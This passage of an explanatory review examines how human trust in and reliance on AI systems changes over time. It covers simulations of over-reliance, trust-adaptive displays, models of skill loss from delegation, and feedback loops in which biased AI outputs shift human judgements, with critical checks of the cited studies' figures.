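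Muir and Moray also reported that trust develops from faith through dependability to predictability, but this finding has not held up as well. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with students and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. The result does not bear on whether operators monitor automation less when they trust it.

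The less often a user checks an AI system's outputs, the longer she takes, on average, to find an error. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 75 percent and every check of a wrong output finds the error. A user who checks 5 percent of outputs at random has a 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 chance of finding an error in each output, so she finds the first one after an average of 1/0.0125 = 80 outputs. If she checks half of them, the average falls to 8.

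| Share checked | Outputs until the first detected error | Wrong outputs accepted before then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 80 | 19 |
| 1 percent | 400 | 99 |

The waits in the table are averages, and individual waits vary widely by chance. About one in ten users who check 5 percent of outputs would still have found nothing after 180. If checks caught only half of the errors, all the waits would double.

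One error also isn't enough to show that the system has become worse, since a user who expects 95 percent accuracy expects some errors. Suppose her trust follows the simple equation with a gain of 0.1, but updates only when she checks an output. If accuracy drops to 75 percent, her trust takes about seven checks to fall halfway from 95 to 75. She reaches that point after 14 outputs if she checks 50 percent of them, and after 140 if she checks 5 percent. The effective gain of the trust loop is the equation's gain, a, times the share of outputs she checks. If she checks less as her trust rises, her trust adjusts most slowly when it is highest. If she stops checking, the effective gain is zero and her trust no longer responds to performance.

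The problem is worse if she counts an unchecked output as a success because nothing went visibly wrong. If the system is 75 percent accurate and she checks 5 percent of its outputs, she counts the unchecked 95 percent as correct, plus three quarters of the outputs she checks. She therefore observes 98.75 percent accuracy, and her trust rises from 95 even though the system has deteriorated.

### Learning from other users

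Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 users with this kind of optimistic feedback. At each step, a user solves a task alone, accepts the AI system's answer unchecked, or checks it. Checking reveals the answer's true quality, while accepting it unchecked provides weaker evidence that makes the system look better than it is. With a poor system, users who learned through checking ended up with less trust than those who didn't (0.497 compared with 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1). This result follows from how Biswas set up the learning and uses no human data.

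The simulated users can also learn from one another by sharing what happened when they used the system. This makes their opinions more alike but hardly changes the average. For example, if two colleagues with trust of 90 and 50 both move to 70, their average is still 70. Biswas compared random networks with networks in which a few users have many connections. With a poor system and hard tasks, the score for accepted errors was 0.30 to 0.31 in both types of network.

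This score counts errors in answers that users accept unchecked, weighted by how serious they are. Biswas calls it over-reliance, but it includes errors that a sensible user would have risked because checking cost more than it was worth. He therefore also measures regret, the loss compared with the best available choice. *(A system that is right often enough can produce accepted errors with no regret.)*

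Average trust can change when people pass on their opinions instead of their experiences. Biswas made the best-connected users either especially trusting, which raised the population's average trust from 0.530 to 0.549, or especially careful, which lowered it to 0.455.

Other people's behavior had a much larger effect in another version, where unchecked use becomes more attractive to a user when her neighbors do it. As Biswas increased the strength of this influence from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks that users checked fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent and the accepted-error score rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the system nor the users' abilities had become worse. Checking declined gradually, but a simplified equation for the same process allows sudden jumps.

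Biswas then tried three remedies with the influence of unchecked use set at 0.3.

| Condition | Share checked | Accepted-error score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible | 4 percent | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Users also see others checking | 100 percent | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Weaker influence of unchecked use | 17 percent | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | 12 percent | not reported | 0.24 |

Making checks visible clearly outperformed the other remedies in Biswas's simulation, but the ranking depends on the strengths he chose for social influence. He set the influence of visible checking at 1.0, more than three times that of unchecked use, and notes that the recovery is only partial at lower strengths. The simulation does not show how strongly real colleagues influence one another. An experiment could measure this by varying whether users see their colleagues' checks.

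### Adjusting the display to the user

A machine might estimate a user's trust and respond when it is too high or too low. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this by changing how much information it shows.

In the task, a participant searches 15 buildings per mission as quickly as possible. Half of the buildings contain gunmen. Searching in heavy armor takes 7 seconds and is always safe. Searching in light armor takes 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen adds a 20-second penalty. A robot inspects each building first and recommends one type of armor. Participants are not told that the robot is right 70 percent of the time.

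The robot's display has three levels of transparency. The low level shows whether the robot detected gunmen and which armor it recommends. The medium level adds a bar with the sensor reading, and the high level also adds seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants can judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues assume that each participant has two hidden states, trust and workload (mental effort), each either low or high. The program infers trust from whether the participant follows the recommendation (compliance), and workload from response time. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions that influence a state the program can only estimate.

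The model was fitted to online data from 196 people, after removing those with extremely slow responses from an initial 221. Each person completed one mission at each transparency level. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.87 percent of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.71 percent of the time. The average response time is about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload.

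The program then works in a loop:

1. Before each building, it takes its current estimate of trust and workload, the new recommendation, and whether the last recommendation was right.
2. It chooses the transparency level with the best expected result, counting both the time lost through armor choices and the time spent deciding.
3. It observes the participant's choice and response time, and updates its estimate.

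The initial estimated probability of high trust is 87 percent. Leaving aside changes in trust between buildings, one accepted recommendation raises this to 99.96 percent, and one rejection lowers it to about 13 percent.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the program, which gave good armor choices a weight of 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95 and quick decisions the rest. The 0.50 version mostly used medium transparency and never showed the thermal images. The other two showed the images when they estimated that the participant was very likely to have high trust, to keep the participant from accepting a wrong recommendation.

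These tests used new participants, 100 in one study and 97 in the other. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best armor choices, followed by medium and low, but low and medium transparency led to quicker decisions. All three feedback versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The 0.91 version led to better choices than fixed medium transparency, but slower decisions.

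Changing the weight therefore changes how much accuracy the program trades for speed. But a display that showed the thermal images in a random half of the buildings would probably also fall between the extremes. To test whether estimating trust helps, the studies would have to compare the program with a random or scheduled mix that used each level as often as the program did. They compared it only with constant displays. Only the first study used low transparency throughout a mission, so the comparison with that level is also between different groups of people.

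### Does compliance reveal trust?

The program's estimate of trust depends almost entirely on the participant's last decision. That decision is a doubtful sign of trust in this task, because the time penalties give people other reasons to accept or reject a recommendation.

| The robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Average cost of light armor | Cost of heavy armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armor | 30 percent | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
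| Heavy armor | 70 percent | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

A participant who knew only the robot's accuracy should wear heavy armor in every building. She would then follow every recommendation of heavy armor and reject every recommendation of light armor, so the program's estimate of her trust would keep rising and falling. Wearing light armor is worthwhile after an all-clear only if she thinks the robot's all-clears are right more than 80 percent of the time, and after an alarm only if she thinks its alarms are right less than 20 percent of the time. Even someone who considers the robot no better than a coin toss should therefore accept a recommendation of heavy armor.

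In the fitted model, the probability of moving to or staying in high trust after a recommendation of heavy armor was above 91 percent at every transparency level. Akash and colleagues call this over-trust in a low-risk situation and attribute it to caution. But caution explains the choice of heavy armor even if participants don't trust the robot.

The thermal images cause a different problem because they change what compliance shows about trust. A participant who sees gunmen in them and puts on heavy armor agrees with the robot without relying on it. If the images show that the robot is wrong, she may reject that recommendation and still trust the robot in general. The model, however, treats compliance as the same evidence of trust at every level of transparency.

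Gao and Lee's model gives two more reasons not to equate trust with reliance. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so a person with little trust in a machine may follow it because she trusts herself even less. And if she switches only when a threshold is crossed, her reliance depends on what she was doing before. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) therefore keeps trust separate from reliance.

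There are still good reasons to use compliance as a measure of trust. It is available after every decision and, unlike a questionnaire, doesn't interrupt the task. Muir and Moray also found a high correlation between trust and use in their process control experiments. And a controller can work without a correct theory of trust if it predicts what people will do, though "likely to comply" would then be a more accurate name for the hidden state. The difference between trust and compliance matters more if a designer wants to reduce over-reliance, because a program that can't distinguish trust from caution may try to correct people who are already making sensible choices.

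### Estimating a driver's state

Work on automated driving measures trust separately from behavior. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people online videos of an automated car meeting a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale and said whether they would take over. In the resulting model, the decision to take over depends on both trust and the type of incident, so someone who takes over because of a truck may still trust the car in general. The researchers used the model to choose a route, then tested that route with 22 people in a driving simulator. The 11 who took it generally gave more positive answers afterward than the 11 who took a route planned without considering trust. These answers reflect how much people liked the drive, but they don't show whether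 people relied on the car appropriately.

In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimate a person's trust, perceived risk and workload while they drive. Twenty people drove a simulated car that could drive itself but let them take control at any time. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. The drivers rated all three states at some stops, and the program recorded once per second whether they were using the automation.

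The equation for each state has the same form as the simple trust equation, but the state moves toward a level that depends on whether the car is in a construction zone. Jeevanandam and Jain fit the equations separately for each driver. Their program keeps a range of possible values, rather than assigning probabilities, and narrows the range with each observation. For example, one driver tended to use the automation when trust was above 0.65 and perceived risk was below 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1. When this driver switches the automation on, the program can rule out some combinations of low trust and high perceived risk.

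Different states predicted reliance for different drivers. This is direct evidence against using a single rule to infer everyone's trust from their behavior, since one driver may take over because the road looks dangerous and another because the car seems unreliable.

Jeevanandam and Jain analyzed 15 of the 20 drivers. Of the other five, three never changed modes in the part of the drive used to fit the model, and two crashed. For 11 drivers, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75 percent of their later ratings. Many of the percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests only about four ratings per driver. A wide range is also more likely to overlap with a rating. One driver's estimated ranges overlapped with every rating but covered an average of 38 percent of all possible values.

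The program also predicted whether drivers would be using the automation 60 seconds later. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a standard probabilistic method and 0.68 for a model that received no new observations. Scores varied widely between drivers and the group was small, so the program's advantage over the probabilistic method is uncertain.

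The data come from human drivers, but the automation never made a mistake. The drivers did not know this, and some took over anyway. The experiment can therefore test whether the program tracks changes in perceived risk and reliance on a difficult road, but not whether it would detect a driver who kept trusting a car that had started to fail.

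## Models of skill and delegation over months and years

In the previous section's plant example, the operator always scored 80 by hand. Over months, that score depends on how often she still works by hand, which in turn depends on the score. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this loop with two equations, one for skill and one for delegation, and work out its long-run outcome.

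### Two equations

Skill, θ (theta), and the delegation level, p, both run from 0 to 1. Someone with skill θ who works alone has an average loss of (1 − θ)², so a skill of 0.4 means a loss of 0.36 and a skill of 1 means perfect work. The AI system has its own skill, θ_a. If the person hands over a share p of her tasks, the average loss is

loss = (1 − p)(1 − θ)² + p(1 − θ_a)²

Her skill changes at the rate

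dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the brackets, for practice, is the share of tasks she does herself multiplied by how much she still has to learn. The second, for forgetting, is the share she hands over multiplied by the skill she could lose and by Δ (delta), which sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons and don't claim that people learn exactly this way.

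Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

The brackets contain her loss minus the AI system's loss. She delegates more when the AI system does better than she does, and less when it does worse. The gain, κ (kappa), sets how quickly she responds to the difference. She considers only current performance and ignores what delegating will do to her skill.

### One end state or two

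Suppose an employer fixes the delegation level. Skill then settles where practice balances forgetting, at

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2 and 30 percent of tasks delegated, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, whether the person starts below that value as a beginner or above it as an expert. Each fixed delegation level has one stable end state because, as skill rises, a person has less left to learn and more to forget.

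When delegation responds to performance, the system has two stable end states. The person either has full skill (θ = 1) and delegates nothing (p = 0), or has no skill (θ = 0) and delegates everything (p = 1). Feedback between skill and delegation reinforces movement toward either state.

Between these end states is a point where both rates are zero but the balance is unstable:

θ = θ_a, p = (1 − θ_a) / (1 − θ_a + Δθ_a)

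Mathematicians call it a saddle because the state approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others, as a ball would on a horse's saddle. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve through the saddle divides the possible starting points. People who start out delegating more than the curve's level for their skill end up with no skill, and those who start out delegating less end up with full skill. The curve never falls as skill rises, so beginners generally have less room to delegate than experts.

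### A worked case

In the paper's default case, the AI system's skill is 0.5, κ is 3 and Δ is 2. The saddle is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. Take a learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 percent of her tasks. The AI system helps her immediately, since her average loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 alone. The two rates are

dθ/dt = 0.24 × (0.42 − 0.24) = 0.043

dp/dt = 0.63 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069

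Both are positive, so at first she gets better at the task while delegating more of it. If her skill passes 0.5 first, she outperforms the AI system and starts to delegate less. If delegation first reaches the level where forgetting cancels practice, which is 43 percent at a skill of 0.4, her skill starts to fall. Huang and Vishnoi's straight-line approximation puts the curve dividing these two outcomes at about p = 0.24 for a skill of 0.4, so her skill starts to fall before it reaches 0.5.

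Solving the equations step by step gives the figures below. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Skill without AI | Skill if p starts at 0.2 | p | Skill if p starts at 0.3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.11 | above 0.99 |

By time 10, the average loss is 0.01 without AI, 0.06 for the learner who started by delegating 20 percent, and 0.25 for the one who started at 30 percent. The benefit from AI ends much earlier than the table suggests. After about a quarter of a time unit, the 30 percent learner would be doing better work if she had never used AI. Her skill is still rising then, and she would have no reason to suspect this.

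Huang and Vishnoi prove in general that if a person starts out less skilled than the AI system, the advantage of using it over working alone eventually ends for good. This happens no later than when they would have matched the system through practice, which takes 0.74 time units in the default case.

### Why a better AI system can mean less skill

If the AI system's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle moves to θ = 0.8 and p = 0.11. The dividing curve is then at or below p = 0.11 for anyone with a skill below 0.8. The learner who started at 20 percent became highly skilled with the weaker system, but now starts on the side of the curve that leads to low skill.

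Delegation falls only once the person outperforms the system, which takes longer when the system is better. Practicing alone from a skill of 0.4, she reaches 0.5 after 0.74 time units and 0.8 after 5.1. With the system available, delegation keeps rising until she outperforms it, which reduces her practice. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI system's skill never shrinks the region of starting points that lead to low skill, and that this region includes any given starting point if the system is capable enough.

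The better system makes a person more likely to end up with low skill, but as long as it keeps working, that person's output is better than it would be with the weaker system. Someone who ends up delegating everything has a loss of 0.25 with the weaker system and 0.04 with the better one.

Other models examine whether output can suffer too. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models people who choose how much effort to make, and looks for cases where a more proficient AI system lowers productivity in the long run. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which more accurate AI doesn't always increase welfare, because people who learn less also add less to shared knowledge.

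### When delegation gives the better output

Huang and Vishnoi's long-run loss depends on the assumption that someone who practices alone approaches perfect performance, because their proof requires the unaided learner to eventually overtake the AI system. On many tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, people would never overtake it, however much they practiced.

Suppose that practice can raise a person's skill only to 0.7 and the AI system's skill is 0.8. If she worked alone, her loss would settle at 0.09, while the system's is 0.04. She never outperforms the system, so delegation only rises. The saddle disappears, and everyone who starts below the ceiling and uses the system at all eventually delegates everything. Their output is then better than they could have produced alone.

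She is still dependent. If performance is 1 minus the loss, her performance with the system (A) is 0.96, her unaided performance now (U) is 0, and her unaided performance if she had never used the system (U*) would have been 0.91. By the formula in the first section, her dependence of 0.96 is the sum of 0.05 in benefit and 0.91 in deskilling. Whether the benefit outweighs the deskilling depends on how often the system is unavailable and whether anyone needs her skill for something else, such as checking the system's work.

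Output can still get worse if the AI system works less well for an unskilled user. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's variations, the quality of delegated work depends partly on the user's skill, because a skilled user gives better instructions and revises the result. If her skill and the system's count equally, delegating still beats working alone at any moment, since the average of her skill and the system's 0.8 is higher than her skill. But once she has lost her skill, the average is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36, four times the loss she would have had working alone with a skill ceiling of 0.7. This seems to be the more worrying case for writing and programming, where the user has to know what to ask for.

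A fall to zero skill is also an extreme case, since the general equations allow unused skill to fade to a level above zero. In another variation, the person learns from the AI system's outputs, and the low-skill state rises to βθ_a/(β + Δ), where β is how strongly she learns from them. With β = 1, Δ = 2 and an AI skill θ_a of 0.8, the low-skill state is 0.27. The two end states also persisted in simulations where the person made random errors when comparing herself with the system. If she overestimates the system, the range of starting conditions that lead to low skill grows.

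### Interventions in the model

An intervention helps in this model if it moves the dividing curve or moves the person across it. Delaying access moves the person. If the learner in the default case practices alone until her skill reaches 0.5 and then delegates 30 percent of her tasks, she starts just below the saddle's 33 percent and keeps improving.

Huang and Vishnoi analyze three changes to how people respond to the AI system:

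- **Cutting back faster.** The person reduces delegation twice as fast as before when she outperforms the system. This enlarges the high-skill region, but the equations change only for people who are already better than the system. It does nothing for the learner who starts at 0.4 and 30 percent, whose skill never gets past 0.43.
- **Counting the cost to skill.** The person adds a cost to every delegated task to reflect the lost practice. A cost of 0.11 raises the system's apparent loss from 0.25 to 0.36, so she treats it as if its skill were 0.4. The same learner then ends up with full skill.
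- **Penalizing detected AI work.** A teacher who detects AI-generated work gives it a loss of 1 − θ_a instead of (1 − θ_a)². Detecting 44 percent of it has the same effect on delegation as the cost of 0.11. With an AI skill of 0.8, even perfect detection raises the loss only from 0.04 to 0.20, so the system remains as attractive as an unpenalized one with a skill of 0.55.

The second and third interventions discourage delegation directly, so they can work while the person still performs worse than the system. They also make her output worse in the short run, because she delegates less to the system.

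### Estimating the model with probe tasks

Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could fit the model to a real person. The researchers would divide her work into periods and record the share of tasks she delegates in each. They would give her randomly chosen probe tasks to do without AI, and estimate her skill as 1 minus the square root of her average loss on them. They would estimate the AI system's skill the same way, from its loss on comparable tasks. They would then use least squares to estimate Δ and κ from the changes from one period to the next.

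The choice must be random because people otherwise decide which tasks to do themselves. If a writer delegates the hard paragraphs and writes the easy ones, the work she does herself may seem to improve while her skill declines.

To illustrate the procedure, Huang and Vishnoi invented data for four periods of 50 tasks. The AI's skill is 0.8, delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent, and the person's estimated skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The fit gives a Δ of 2.38, a κ of 4.59 and a saddle at a delegation level of 0.096, which puts the person in the low-skill region from the start. Real data would be much noisier. In the invented data, the average loss on unaided tasks rises from 0.09 to 0.1024 between the first two periods. If the loss on single tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 40 unaided tasks would have a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than that rise.

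The model predicts that people on opposite sides of the estimated curve will move apart, that early practice will change where people near the curve end up, and that a better AI system will lower the curve. These predictions are testable, but Huang and Vishnoi have not tested them on people, and they describe the model as qualitative.

### Park, Kim and Han's threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make bolder claims with similar equations. They write H for human capability, D for delegation and K for AI capability:

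dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here α is the rate of learning, β the rate of forgetting and γ the response to the gap between the AI system and the person. A small number, ε, lets someone with no skill start learning. The last term represents social pressure, which leads people to delegate more when the population's average delegation, D̄, is high. For K below 1, this model also has a high-skill and a low-skill end state with a saddle between them.

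Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some randomness. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

The equations have no threshold at K = 0.85, since the high-skill state remains stable for every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulations and the equations to random variation, which pushes people across the dividing curve. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so a system at 0.85 outperforms them from the first step. When they solved the equations from a capability of 0.95 and almost no delegation, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. A regulator therefore couldn't find the 0.85 threshold by examining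 AI systems alone. The threshold also varies with scope, their term for the share of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

They nevertheless compare it with test scores. Dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests gives an average of 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models. They call these averages upper bounds because tests may overstate what AI systems can do in practice.

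### Does 20 percent practice protect skill?

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, final capability was 0.159 without the rule, 0.305 with 20 percent mandatory practice and 0.528 with 40 percent.

Park and colleagues report that 20 percent practice preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline, and write that such a rule would preserve most human capability. The 92 percent figure is correct, but the baseline is so low that the simulated people still lose more than 60 percent of the capability they started with. Their capability gets above 0.5, the paper's mark of resilience, only with 40 percent practice.

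Even 0.305 may be too optimistic, because it is an average over the last 20 of 200 steps and capability may still have been falling. Under the capability equation, with the paper's baseline rates of 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, a person who permanently does only 20 percent of her tasks herself ends up at 0.007. She needs to do more than about 38 percent to stay well above zero. Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives 0.11 for 20 percent practice with their default decay. These numbers depend on rates that nobody has measured well, but neither model gives much support to the idea that one AI-free day a week is enough.

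In a related simulation, human capability rose from 0.127 to 0.346 when the AI system was unavailable a quarter of the time, because the outages forced people to practice. These figures don't account for the harm to people's work during outages, which scheduled practice would avoid.

### How well the data support the model

Park and colleagues estimate forgetting rates from four earlier studies, including a school trial with GPT-4 and a study of colonoscopy. For each study, they use

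β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

A 17 percent deficit after four school sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session. Any decline gives some value of β, so no result could have contradicted the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom". The formula also holds delegation constant and leaves out learning, so it can't test the feedback between skill and delegation.

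Some of the declines are doubtful too. Park and colleagues treat pilots' 38 percent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of capability. They also convert a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a loss of about 30 percent in navigation, but a correlation describes how consistently two things vary together, so it can't show how much ability anyone lost.

The model's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. Internet adoption in each country is the proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variance in 102 scores. It also has the best BIC, a standard measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, at 521 compared with 547 for exponential decay and 541 for separate straight lines (lower is better).

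This comparison looks biased toward Park and colleagues' model. Its three shared parameters can't explain why Finland and Indonesia had such different scores in 2003, so the model apparently takes each country's starting score from the data. The exponential model also takes starting scores from the data, but it does so with 15 country-specific parameters, which the BIC penalizes. Counting 15 starting scores as parameters in Park and colleagues' model would add about 69 points to its BIC, raising it to about 590, the worst of the three.

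Internet adoption is also a poor substitute for delegation to AI. It rose almost everywhere during these years, while schools and families changed in many other ways, and the series ends before most students had access to a language model. Park and colleagues also treat adoption as an external input to the model, so falling skill can't increase delegation in this test. Even a perfect fit would therefore not show whether there are two end states.

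According to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*, the average mathematics score in countries of the OECD, which runs PISA, fell another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463. Students who didn't use chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the difference. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* adds that frequent AI users did better if they had been taught to judge AI-generated information.

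Differences within the United Kingdom show how hard it is to isolate the effect of technology. In *A first look at PISA 2025*, Ashman (2026) reports that England's results roughly held while Scotland and Wales continued to decline in reading and mathematics. He attributes this to teaching policy. He has strong views on teaching, but a difference in internet access seems no more likely to explain it.

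Park and colleagues accept that their PISA analysis can't establish causation. They also write that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its threshold or its two end states. Individual-level surveys have a similar problem. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that studies at a single point in time link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking but don't show that anyone's skill declined.

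### How irreversible is the loss?

Park and colleagues argue that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their estimate depends on ε, the capacity to relearn from nothing. If ε is zero, a person with no skill can never learn, so the loss is permanent by assumption. They set ε at 0.01 and state that going from zero capability to 0.5 would take about 2,000 time units.

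Their own equation gives a much shorter time. Without delegation and with a learning rate of 0.05, the time from 0 to 0.5 is

ln(102) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 time units

The figure of 2,000 seems to have been calculated without allowing for the way learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues report that recovery takes 77.8 time units for the same ε, and 28 for an ε of 0.25, the value they use for someone who retains some of what she learned. A person who delegates everything takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 at the baseline forgetting rate. Recovery in this model therefore takes about as long as the loss, and not centuries after a decade of delegation.

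Huang and Vishnoi's model also allows skill to recover. The learner whose skill had fallen to 0.11 by time 10 would get back to 0.4 in about 2.2 time units if she lost access to the AI system. She stays in the low-skill state while the system is available because it outperforms her, so she has no immediate reason to practice.

Researchers would have to keep testing real people after the AI system is removed to find out how quickly they regain lost skill. A single withdrawal test can show that a person has lost skill, but not whether they regain it within a week of ordinary work.

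## When the AI system also learns from the person

In the models of skill and delegation, the person changes while the AI system stays the same. Many AI systems also change, because developers train them on what users do. A system can learn from people's labels (a doctor's diagnoses), their choices (which video they click) or their approval (a thumbs-up for an answer). Pedreschi (2025) describes a potentially endless loop in which users' choices become training data for models, which then shape users' preferences.

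If the system learns a person's mistakes and she learns from the system, each can also make the other worse, even if both started out nearly right.

### How a bias grows

Suppose a person's judgements are off by an average of b points, and developers retrain the AI system on her judgements every round. Two lines describe the loop:

AI system's bias = g × b

b(next) = b + w × (AI system's bias − b)

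Here g is how strongly the system reproduces her bias, and w is how far she moves toward the system's answers each round. If g is 1.25 and w is 0.2, her bias goes from b to b + 0.2 × 0.25b, or 1.05b. It grows by 5 percent a round and doubles in about 14 rounds.

The growth per round is w(g − 1), so a system that reproduces her bias exactly (g = 1) leaves it unchanged, however much she listens to it. Learning some of the right answers counteracts the growth, and if this removes more than 5 percent of her bias each round, the bias shrinks. The table starts from a bias of 4 points.

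| Round | AI system trained only once | Retrained every round | Retrained, with 8 percent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 28 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 1.7 |

If developers train the system only once, the person's bias levels off at 5 points, the same as the system's. Her bias keeps growing only if they retrain the system on data from people it has already influenced, so an experiment without such retraining can't demonstrate a runaway loop.

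### Bias passed from people to AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured both halves of this loop. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time, a bias of 3.1 points. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, the network answered "more sad" 65.3 percent of the time, so g was about 5.

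The value of g depends on how noisy the training answers are. When Glickman and Sharot used correct answers but switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", the network's bias was exactly 3 points. When they used random answers with the same 3-point tilt, the network answered "more sad" every time. Random answers contain no information about individual sets of faces, so a network predicts them best by always giving the more common answer. The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people (66 percent compared with 63 percent), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

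Next, 50 new participants did the task alone and then judged 300 more sets in six blocks. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They gave their first answers before seeing the network's, so those answers show what they had learned from earlier sets. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9 percent at baseline to an average of 56.3 percent with the network (d = 0.84), and reached 61.4 percent in the last block. By then, participants had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias, roughly what they would have if they had closed 20 percent of the remaining gap in each block.

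For a human-only comparison, 50 people took the network's place. They studied 100 sets with the first group's answers and then judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not reliably more often than the first group. Another 50 people then saw this group's answers. Two more groups of 50 received false information about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
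|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | AI system | 33 percent | 50.7 to 61.4 percent |
| AI system | Person | 17 percent | 50.5 to 55.3 percent |
| People | AI system | 32 percent | 49.0 to 54.6 percent |
| People | Person | 11 percent | No reliable change |

The people in the human-only chain had a bias of about 5 points, compared with 15 for the network, so this result doesn't show that participants would resist an equally biased person. But the label did matter, since the same human answers had an effect when participants thought they came from an AI system.

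In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5.0 points, a fifth of the algorithm's (d = 0.72). An algorithm that was always right reduced the average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

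The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. White men made up 85 percent of the financial managers it generated. Participants judged which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. After seeing the generated images, they picked a white man in 38.2 percent of trials, up from 32.4 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The experiment had 100 participants, and the two groups' changes differed by 0.46 standard deviations. This shows that the images had an effect, but ordinary photographs with the same share of white men might have had the same effect.

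Glickman and Sharot warn of a "snowball effect", but the face experiment demonstrates only one pass, from people to a network to other people. The network didn't then learn from the people it had biased. A second pass could not have had the same fivefold gain, because five times the 11.4 points of the last block would exceed the maximum bias of 50. People also correct themselves to some extent. Without any AI system, the first group's bias fell from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 in the later ones.

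### Does repeated retraining converge?

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, consider a company that trains each new model on the decisions people made with the previous one. They plot the quality of people's decisions against the quality of the model that helped them. If the next model reproduces those decisions perfectly, its quality equals theirs. Quality then rises from one round to the next when people improve on the model's answers and falls when they make them worse. It stops changing at a stable point, where people's decisions with the model are as good as the model's own answers.

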